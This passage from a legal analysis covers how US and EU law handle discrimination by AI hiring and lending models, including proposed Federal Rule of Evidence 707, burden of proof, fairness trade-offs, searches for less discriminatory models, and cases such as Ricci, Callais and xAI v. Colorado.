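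Rule 702 also applies when an employer tries to prove that its model did not discriminate. An expert who relied only on the model's written reasoning would have trouble defending that method as reliable, because models often omit factors that changed their answers.

### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but a witness who operated the software may not be an expert. Suppose a recruiter tells the court that she asked the screening system why it had rejected the applicant, and it answered that he lacked experience. The system generated that answer after the rejection, and it is not a record of how the system reached its decision. The recruiter cannot say whether the answer is true, and nobody can cross-examine the system.

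Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence but leave a gap. His example, reported in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), is a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, which no rule squarely prevents. His article proposes a solution based on hearsay, the rule that limits second-hand statements. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) doubts that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is cross-examination.

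The committee instead drafted a new Rule 707. When no expert presents a machine's output, the rule would apply most of Rule 702's requirements to it if the same output from a person would count as expert testimony. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment ran until February 2026.

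A few commenters said there was no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

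The explanatory note to the draft would matter in discrimination cases because it tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable, though evidence of a low error rate could overcome that finding. The recruiter's testimony would almost certainly fail. A plaintiff who relied on a chatbot's analysis of the employer's data, without an expert, would have the same problem.

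Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to help anyone soon. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided to consult technical specialists before publishing the revised draft. It scheduled an October symposium to consider whether a rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In the meantime, judges can use their general powers to exclude unreliable or misleading evidence, but different judges may treat the same output differently.

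### *Danfoss* and the burden of proof

These rules leave the risk of uncertainty mostly with the American plaintiff. If the experts disagree and the jury cannot tell whether the model used her sex, she loses a disparate treatment claim. Under European law, the employer can lose in the same situation.

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not how the company had calculated it. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85% more on average than the women. In *Danfoss* (1989), the CJEU held that an employer whose pay system totally lacks transparency must prove that its practice is not discriminatory if a woman shows that, across a relatively large number of employees, women earn less on average than men. The court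 reasoned that women would otherwise have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

The court also said that if supplements for flexibility favoured men because women had less freedom to vary their hours, the employer would have to justify them by showing that this flexibility mattered for the particular job. If supplements for the quality of work consistently favoured men, the court would assume that the employer had misapplied the criterion, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.

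An opaque scoring model resembles the pay supplements at Danfoss, since outsiders can see the result but not how the parts add up. If the ruling were applied to hiring, a plaintiff who showed a clear gap in pass rates would not need a Shapley value or the model's weights. The employer would need them, or something better, and the weaknesses of these methods would count against its defence. EU directives now contain a general version of the rule, which the CJEU applied in *CHEZ*.

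Job applicants still have difficulty getting the facts that shift the burden of proof. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that she had no right to see the file of the person the company hired, but that a court deciding whether to shift the burden could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything. A deployer that withholds its pass rates would take a similar risk. The UK Supreme Court was less generous in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), which concerned a postman who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical jobs at his own employer. It held that a tribunal may, but need not, draw conclusions from an employer's failure to call the decision-makers as witnesses, and that the claimant must first prove facts that point to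 discrimination.

If the burden of proof shifts to the employer, an employer that did not discriminate may lose because it cannot prove that its complicated model did not discriminate. The usual answer is that the employer chose the model and could have chosen one that it could test and explain. That is persuasive for a large company that negotiates with vendors, but less so for a small one that has to take whatever the market offers.

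An American court could partly achieve this under *Burdine*, which requires the employer's reason to be "clear and reasonably specific" so that the plaintiff has a fair chance to challenge it. If the warehouse company can say only that the model gave the applicant a low score, a judge might decide that it has not given a reason. The applicant would then win if the jury accepted the facts in her opening case. But a judge might equally accept as a reason that the company rejected everyone below the cut-off, and the applicant would again have to prove why the model scored her below it.

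## Whether accuracy justifies unequal outcomes, and the search for alternatives

An employer that cannot explain its model may still be able to show that the model works. If the warehouse company proves that people with high scores make better supervisors, it has a defense to a disparate impact claim, even if the model passes far fewer women than men. The applicant then has to identify a less discriminatory alternative, such as a different model.

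### Prediction as a built-in defence

In their 2016 article, Barocas and Selbst doubted that disparate impact law would catch many models. US courts and the Uniform Guidelines accept a selection method if its results predict job performance. Employers traditionally showed this by comparing people's test scores with their later performance. Training a model involves much the same comparison, because the training program searches past records for whatever predicts the label. An employer using the model therefore already has evidence for its defence, and Barocas and Selbst wrote that Title VII "would appear to bless its use" even when the correlations reflect past prejudice or flawed data.

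That evidence can be weak, because almost any correlation is statistically significant in a large enough dataset. With 100,000 records, a correlation of 0.02 between score and performance is about six standard errors from zero, yet the score explains only 0.04% of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts replace significance tests with a flexible test of reasonableness and also ask whether the model is based on the important functions of the particular job.

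Kim and Eisler expect an employer that cannot interpret its model to have difficulty with the defence, because the employer must explain why the model needs its particular inputs and weights.

Courts have not usually required this much. An employer with a written test need not know why people who get question 12 right make better supervisors, as long as high scorers do the job better. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), which Kim and Eisler cite, the Supreme Court rejected a paper mill's validation study partly because supervisors had ranked the workers without clear criteria, so nobody could tell what the rankings measured. By the same reasoning, a court should distrust a model trained on vague ratings. But an opaque model that reliably predicts accidents or output would probably pass, so Barocas and Selbst's worry seems justified for such models.

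Grimmelmann and Westreich's stricter standard would change this, because a correlation with good performance would not be enough. *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, their reply to Barocas and Selbst, sets out the standard in a judgment by the supreme court of the fictional state of Zootopia. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion on Title VII would instead make the defence easier to establish.

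In lending, accuracy has often been enough in practice to justify unequal outcomes. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. One lawyer's institution compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with that group's past default rates. If the model does not widen the historical gap between groups, the institution considers it low risk. A lender with this policy may never check whether a different model would approve more of the Black applicants who would repay.

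### Why one model has several disparities

The lender's argument relies on base rates, meaning how often the predicted outcome occurs in each group. Different base rates can explain a gap in refusals, but they also make it impossible to treat the groups equally by every measure.

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups for a high-risk loan. If it lent to everyone, 20% of group A and 50% of group B would default.

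| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Defaulters the model refuses | 160 | 400 |
| Good borrowers the model refuses | 40 | 100 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 50% |
| Share of refusals that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters refused | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 5% | 20% |

The lender can truthfully say that its refusals are equally reliable in both groups and that it catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A.

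Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation behind this conflict:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR,

where p is the base rate, PPV is the share of positive predictions that are right, and TPR is the share of true cases that the model finds. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags, which here means good borrowers it refuses. The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N non-cases gives the rate.

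Suppose a lender's model catches 80% of defaulters in each group, and 80% of its refusals are right. If 50% of group B and 20% of group A would default, the lender wrongly refuses 20% of the people in group B who would repay (1 × 0.25 × 0.8), but only 5% of those in group A (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8). To lower group B's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of refusals right, the lender could catch only 20% of B's defaulters. If it still wanted to catch 80% of them, 94% of its refusals in group B would have to be right, compared with 80% in group A.

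Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both statements were true of the records from Broward County, Florida, which showed reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

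Disparate impact cases usually begin with selection rates. In the lending example, these are 80% for group A and 50% for group B, a ratio of 0.63. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, stress that courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive. They consider it a crude measure that will flag some practices that don't need further scrutiny and miss some that do.

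The other measures matter more when the lender tries to justify the gap. If 80% of its refusals were correct in group A but only 60% in group B, it could not attribute the whole gap to different base rates, because the model would also be making worse predictions about B. Even equal reliability would not be enough to justify the gap, because the recorded outcomes may poorly reflect what the decision-maker should care about.

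### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

The health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019 predicted patients' costs accurately, but health systems used it to choose patients for a programme of extra care.

The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, along with their medical records and costs from 2013 to 2015. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Patients of both races with the same score cost about the same, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year.

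Obermeyer's team then trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team also worked with the original model's developer, which used data from 3.7 million patients to test a label that combined health and cost. With this label, Black patients were still sicker than white patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

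Testing how well the model predicted cost would not have exposed this problem, and even the best possible cost model would have had it. A hospital that defended the model as accurate would still have to explain why it predicted cost when its purpose was to find sick people. The objection is strongest when, as here, the label measures something other than what the user cares about. It is weaker against a lender that predicts default, because default is what the lender wants to avoid. The warehouse company falls in between. If it trained its model on how long people stayed in the job, it would need to show that staying is related to supervising well.

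### Equally accurate models with unequal results

Even with a good label, there is rarely a single best model, because developers can often build many models that make about the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the warehouse company, and 200 of each would be good supervisors.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
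|---|---|---|
| Good men passed | 180 | 160 |
| Other men passed | 40 | 35 |
| Good women passed | 120 | 140 |
| Other women passed | 20 | 25 |
| Total passed | 360 | 360 |
| Good supervisors among them | 300 | 300 |
| Women's pass rate ÷ men's | 0.64 | 0.85 |

The company gets 300 good candidates out of 360 with either model, so it has no obvious business reason to prefer Model 1. Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and others argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that equally accurate but less discriminatory models often exist, and that the law should therefore require firms to make a reasonable search for them.

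Whether Model 2 counts as a less discriminatory alternative depends on the definition. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which develops a statistical test for whether any alternative exists, requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. Model 2 does not qualify because it makes 75 mistakes about men, compared with 60 under Model 1, although it reduces mistakes about women from 100 to 85. Title VII's test is based on the employer's need, which Model 2 meets equally well, so the paper's definition seems too strict for a hiring case. But it does draw attention to the 20 good men who pass under Model 1 and not under Model 2.

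A developer can automate the search. The oldest method, drop-one analysis, removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks without too much loss of accuracy. Other methods retrain the model thousands of times with different settings and, among the versions that perform well enough, keep the one with the smallest disparity. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun treat the search as an optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). They set the highest rates of false positives and false negatives that the lender will accept, and a program looks for the model weights that give the smallest disparity within those limits. The program can also certify that no other weights within the limits would give a smaller disparity, but only for models that are simple weighted sums and only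 on the data provided.

### The limits of a search

The mathematics seldom gives a firm a good excuse. A perfectly accurate model has to reproduce the gap in base rates, so at some point accuracy and equal selection rates conflict. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out where that point lies. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants it accepts minus λ times the share of bad applicants it accepts, where λ reflects how costly the second kind of mistake is. An alternative with equal selection rates and no loss of usefulness exists as long as the current model's usefulness is at most

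U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (r₁ − r₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group, with r₁ the larger.

In the lending example, the model accepts 1,160 of the 1,300 good borrowers (89%) and 140 of the 700 defaulters (20%). With λ = 1, its usefulness is 0.69. The limit is 1 − (1,000/1,300) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.77, so in principle the lender could accept both groups at the same rate and achieve higher usefulness than it does now.

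But the rule that reaches 0.77 refuses everyone who would default, which nobody can do without knowing the future, and it also refuses 300 good borrowers in group A. As Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, their result refutes the claim that no alternative can exist, but does not show that a lender could find one. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. A firm with full information about its applicants could still find a model very close to the least discriminatory one, so this difficulty is also a weak excuse if the law only requires firms to avoid sizeable, unnecessary disparities.

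When a plaintiff presents an alternative model, the court faces the more practical problem of judging whether it would work on new people. Developers normally test a model on records kept out of its training, because a model can do well on the records it was trained on just by memorising them. By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff's expert may have seen all the records, leaving none for such a test. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that accepts everyone in the old data who turned out well and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the first group and has no disparity on the second, but it is useless. They conclude that a court should ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to perform as well on new people, and should be wary of an elaborate model that beats a simple one on a small dataset. A court could also order the company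 to seal some records before either side's expert starts work. That would help less in lending, where it can take years to learn who repaid, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Hindsight is another problem. Suppose the warehouse company builds two models that look equally good and equally fair in tests, and picks one at random. Two years of applications then show that the other would have passed more women. Laufer and colleagues think a court deciding whether the company did wrong should use only the data the company had when it chose. Later data would help decide which model the company should use from now on.

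Laufer's team also tested whether the gains from a simple search carry over to new records. They trained 10,000 versions of each of several models on two public datasets. They then repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, kept the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records, and measured its disparity on another. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the search reduced the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average version. Usefulness rose slightly for one type of model and fell for another. On the German Credit dataset, which is much smaller and had little disparity before the search, there was no reliable improvement.

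Even when the search worked, it often missed the fairest version. For the most accurate type of model on the Adult data, the search picked the version that was fairest on new records only 30% to 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so a court should not treat that rejection as proof of wrongdoing. Retraining also has diminishing returns. If each retraining is an independent draw, the 100th model has only a 1% chance of beating the previous 99, so a firm can reasonably argue for stopping there unless it has a better method available.

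### How much accuracy a firm must give up

US agencies have differed on whether a less discriminatory alternative must be as effective as the policy it would replace. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) reports that HUD refused to require that alternatives in housing be "equally effective", and that the regulator of the large mortgage companies suggested that an alternative could be comparably effective and still involve some small cost. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB identified alternatives to their policies on dealer markups that would have reduced the companies' interest revenue. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII, employers would not have to accept any such loss.

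Lenders differ just as much. Black and colleagues heard of some that would accept a 1% or 2% loss in performance and others that would accept none. One vendor had met modellers who argued that a change of one millionth in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Two interviewees thought such strictness inconsistent, and one pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. A lender that accepts that loss seems to have little reason to reject a 1% loss that would narrow a racial gap. The lender could answer that the losses add up, since a weaker model will deteriorate too, but that hardly justifies refusing any loss at all.

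The most detailed public dispute on this question concerns Upstart, a lending platform whose models use borrowers' education as well as their finances. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly served minorities. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

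Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, found no evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though the monitor's method could not rule out that combinations of inputs did. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for further review. But the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need to predict default and early repayment, and looked for an alternative model.

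The monitor found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended a procedure for future versions, which would reject an alternative that performed meaningfully worse, created a new disparity for another group, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Upstart adopted nearly all of the procedure. It also agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's, although it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the rate fell below 80%, because of the cost.

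The parties could not agree on what "meaningfully worse" meant. Because nobody can know exactly how a model will perform, the monitor calculated a range of likely performance for the existing model, called the Uncertainty Interval, and treated any alternative within that range as good enough. Upstart wanted to compare the two models' accuracy directly. It argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make Upstart's models unacceptably inaccurate. It also argued that its business depends on investors who care a great deal about accuracy.

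Suppose the existing model is right about 8,400 of 10,000 past loans and the alternative is right about 8,350. The existing model's accuracy is 84%, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the alternative's 83.5% falls within that margin. But both models scored the same loans, so they can be compared on the loans where they disagree. If they disagree about only 250 loans and the existing model is right about 150 of those, its lead of 50 loans is more than three standard errors. That is strong evidence that the existing model is more accurate, even though the alternative falls within its margin of error.

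That supports Upstart's statistical objection, but not the conclusion that the alternative fails. The legal question is whether the alternative serves the company's need, and a difference can be real but too small to matter. With enough loans, Upstart's comparison could detect a difference of a hundredth of a point. The monitor warned that if lenders may insist on exactly equal performance, "less discriminatory models may rarely if ever be adopted." A better rule would have the lender state in advance how large a financial loss would affect its business, and apply the same figure when deciding whether to retrain a model for other reasons.

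Upstart also offered its own alternative model, which it said could substantially reduce the gap in approvals, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

### Who has to search

Title VII leaves the search for alternatives to the plaintiff, but a rejected applicant would need the company's training data and outcomes, as well as an expert, to build a rival model. The company can search while it is building the model, when changes are easiest to make. That is a good reason to put the duty to search on the company, or on its vendor if the vendor trained the model.

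Lending already works this way to some extent. Federal examiners can inspect lenders' models whether or not anyone has complained, and the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that these examinations, far more than lawsuits, made their firms look for alternatives. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Much of that pressure has gone now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from its rules. Employers never faced routine examinations of this kind.

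The examinations did not guarantee a serious search for alternatives. Most firms relied on drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time. Several engineers considered it useless for complex models because the remaining inputs can carry the same information. At one firm, an executive could overrule the fair lending team and accept the legal risk. Another firm often did not test ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify them as standard practice. A search also requires comparing results by race or sex, but many lenders kept data on race and sex from the people who built the models because they feared that using it would itself be discrimination.

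Massachusetts put the duty on the lender in its 2025 case against Earnest Operations. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) alleges that Earnest failed to test for disparate impact and trained its models on arbitrary human decisions. One input was the average default rate at the school an applicant had attended, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. Earnest also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. In the settlement, it agreed to stop using the school default rate and the immigration rule.

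The school default rate may well have helped predict who would repay. But it measured how other people from the same school had managed their debts, and a lender could look at the applicant's own finances instead. Finding this alternative did not require training thousands of models. The state also treated the failure to test as a violation in itself, so it could act without first building a better model.

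## Whether correcting for unequal outcomes is itself disparate treatment

The lenders that kept data on race and sex from their model builders had a legal reason to worry. A developer cannot look for a model that rejects fewer women unless it knows which applicants are women, and if it adopts such a model, it does so partly because the model helps women. Disparate impact law encourages this, but disparate treatment law protects men too. A man whom the new model rejects and the old one would have approved can claim that the company turned him down because of his sex.

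Banks and colleagues distinguish three cases. An AI system can produce unequal results, it can produce them through proxies for race, and a person can look at the results and choose a different model to even them out. A person takes race into account only in the last case. A rule requiring decision-makers to ignore race could therefore leave the disparities in place and forbid attempts to reduce them.

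Title VII limits what an employer may do to correct a disparity. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only governments, but a government might violate it by pressuring private companies to make decisions based on race.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In New Haven, Connecticut, 118 firefighters took exams in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). Both minority pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenants, and the ten candidates who ranked high enough to be considered were all white. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for disparate treatment.

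In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that New Haven had rejected the exam results because of the race of the people who did well, and that the city's wish to avoid discriminating did not change that. An employer may reject results for this reason only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A gap in pass rates is not enough, because an employer can still win by showing that its test relates to the job. New Haven's consultants had interviewed officers and observed them on duty before writing the questions, and the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were invalid or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

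Suppose the warehouse company scores its 1,500 applicants and then finds that the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Under *Ricci*, it could not throw out the scores for that reason alone. It would first need strong evidence that the scores do not predict performance, or that a less discriminatory model would work as well. The same evidence would make up much of the rejected women's case if they sued the company.

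*Ricci* may matter less at the design stage, before anyone has applied, which is when a developer does most of its work. The Court said that Title VII lets an employer consider, while designing a test, how to give people of every race a fair chance. It objected to the employer changing its plan after candidates had taken the exam, for which some had studied for months.

The Court decided the case under Title VII and did not decide the constitutional question. Justice Scalia thought it would eventually have to, and predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection. He wrote that the disparate impact provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they often require employers to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions based on those results.

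### *Louisiana v. Callais*

The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) was about voting, but opponents of disparate impact now rely on it in employment too. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting rules that result in denying or abridging the right to vote on account of race. Congress added the language about results in 1982, after four justices read the original text to cover only purposeful discrimination.

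After the 2020 census, Louisiana drew a map that gave Black voters a majority in one of its six congressional districts. A federal judge held that this probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, so the state drew a second majority-Black district, which stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. A group of voters who described themselves as non-Black challenged the new map as a racial gerrymander.

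On April 29, 2026, the Court struck down the map 6–3. A state needs a compelling reason to sort voters by race. The Court accepted that complying with Section 2 can be such a reason, but held that Section 2 had not required the second district. The Court now reads Section 2 to impose liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Congress passed Section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only purposeful discrimination in voting, and the Court reasoned that a ban on "mere disparate impact" would enforce a right the amendment does not contain.

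Justice Kagan, in a dissent that two other justices joined, accused the majority of trying "to convert an effects test, as commanded by Congress, into a purpose test". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), she called proof of a racial motive "nearly impossible", because a state can simply say that it drew its districts for partisan advantage.

The majority replied that a court need not find intent. It imagined a state whose mapping software produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and which rejects them all without a legitimate reason. A company that rejected every less discriminatory model its own search produced would be in a similar position. But a challenger must now offer a map that meets all the state's legitimate goals, including its political ones, and may not use race as a criterion in drawing it. If courts applied that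 rule to hiring, a plaintiff's expert could not train a model to reduce the disparity, and could find a less discriminatory one only by chance, in a search that ignored race and sex.

Neither case decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional, or whether choosing a fairer model before using it is disparate treatment. Part of the reasoning in *Callais* also fits Title VII badly for private employers, because Congress regulated them mainly under its power over interstate commerce, which it can use without enforcing a constitutional right. The reasoning applies more directly to state and local governments as employers, because Congress relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to cover them. For private employers, the main constitutional objection is still Scalia's, that the law pushes them to decide by race. The Office of Legal Counsel adopted that objection in its June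 2026 opinion on Title VII.

Banks and colleagues nonetheless think *Callais* endangers disparate impact law generally. They describe Section 2 as perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to pay attention to racial effects, and they doubt that less explicit statutes can justify race-conscious action if Section 2 cannot. They read the decision to mean that only an effort to counter intentional discrimination justifies taking race into account. On June 2, an unsigned emergency order that reinstated Alabama's congressional maps referred to "our colorblind Constitution", as Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* (2026) reported. One phrase in such an order is weak evidence, but it supports their prediction.

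### *xAI v. Colorado*

The first major lawsuit to apply this argument to an AI law began on April 9, 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a 2024 Colorado statute requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Its complaint also quoted Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have to defend the law, as calling it "really problematic" in August 2025 (xAI, 2026).

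The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated equal protection in two ways. First, it argued that the law compelled discrimination, because a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics" when they build and use a model (complaint quoted in Proskauer, 2026). Second, it argued that the law authorised discrimination by exempting systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

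The claim about compulsion is the broader one, since it would threaten any state law that holds companies responsible for effects, but it is overstated. A developer can often reduce a disparity by changing something unrelated to anyone's group, such as a label that measures costs when the user cares about health, or the school default rate that Earnest agreed to stop using. The developer needs group data to discover the disparity, but discovering it does not require treating any applicant differently. The claim is stronger where the disparity comes from accurate predictions and different base rates, because a company may then be able to comply only by adjusting for group membership.

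The objection to the exemption is narrower, because a state that declines to punish a diversity programme has not ordered anyone to run one, and Title VII would still apply to an employer that ran one. But the exemption made legality depend on which groups a company meant to help, and the current Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected that distinction.

No court has ruled on either argument. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that on April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Colorado would not enforce the law until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI would make that request within 28 days after the state adopted final rules for the 2024 law or a replacement. The legislature then replaced the law with one that has no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says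 this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them.

McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement too. Their equal protection claims would be weaker because the new act mostly requires notices and human review. Their best remaining claim may be that the act compels speech. The state's rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26, so the 28 days had not begun. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says the office must adopt the rules before January 1, 2027.

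### Affirmative action or ordinary design

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argue in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that American courts will probably treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Court rulings had already forbidden universities to give race a fixed numerical weight in admissions, and fairness methods generally quantify group differences. The Supreme Court has since ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

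Ho and Xiang base a possible defence on government contracting cases, which allow a public body to use explicit racial remedies for discrimination it was responsible for. A developer would have to measure how much of a disparity comes from the deployer's own past discrimination and correct only that much. This remains possible in principle after *Callais*, where the Court accepted "remediating specific, identified instances of past discrimination" as a compelling reason. St George's medical school might have qualified, because its own admissions panel had discriminated. A lender whose data reflect housing segregation would not, because the Court does not accept remedying the effects of discrimination in society at large as a compelling reason.

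Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the first question is whether a company has discriminated at all, and that affirmative action doctrine, which is used to decide whether discrimination is justified, skips it. A developer makes many choices about labels, data and inputs, and no version of the model is a neutral baseline for judging the others. If a developer notices that its records include too few Black borrowers and collects more data on them, white applicants lose only the advantage they had because the model misjudged Black applicants.

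Kim's argument is persuasive for corrections that remove an error, but less so when a developer accepts worse predictions to narrow a gap, because some applicants then lose out even though the original model's predictions about them were correct. How well each view fits also depends on when the developer uses the protected characteristic. The developer can use it to measure a disparity, to choose among finished models, to train a model toward equal results, or to treat people differently when scoring them.

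### Measuring disparities

Comparing pass rates does not by itself change anyone's result. Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines have directed employers to keep records that would reveal adverse impact. *Ricci* also allows employers to design a fair test, which would be hard to do without looking at how different groups performed. Kim would not consider this measurement discriminatory, and Ho and Xiang are mainly concerned with the adjustments that follow it.

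Lenders that aren't allowed to ask about race often estimate it from surnames and addresses. If 80% of people with a certain surname in a certain neighbourhood are Hispanic, an analyst can count each applicant with that surname and neighbourhood as 0.8 of a Hispanic applicant when calculating approval rates. These estimates can be wrong about individuals, but such errors matter less when calculating an average than they would when deciding on one person's application.

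The argument against measuring racial outcomes is that it leads to decisions based on race. Scalia objected to a law that requires employers both to evaluate racial outcomes and to act on them. His objection is reasonable against a legal duty that punishes companies for the results they find, but weak against measurement itself. In practice, a company that measures a gap and then changes its model creates evidence of its motive. A company that never measures cannot be accused of changing its model because of race, so legal uncertainty gives companies a reason not to measure.

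### Choosing among finished models

In the earlier example of two equally accurate models, the warehouse company would find as many good supervisors with Model 2 as with Model 1, and would pass more women. If it picks Model 2, it applies the same formula and cut-off to every applicant and doesn't use sex as an input.

A federal appeals court approved something very similar in *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). After about 25,000 people had taken a 25-part police exam, the county's experts chose to count only nine parts, a combination that would predict performance adequately with less adverse impact. The court held that this did not discriminate against the candidates who did worse as a result, because the county had scored everyone the same way. It distinguished wanting to reduce a test's adverse impact from wanting to harm white candidates.

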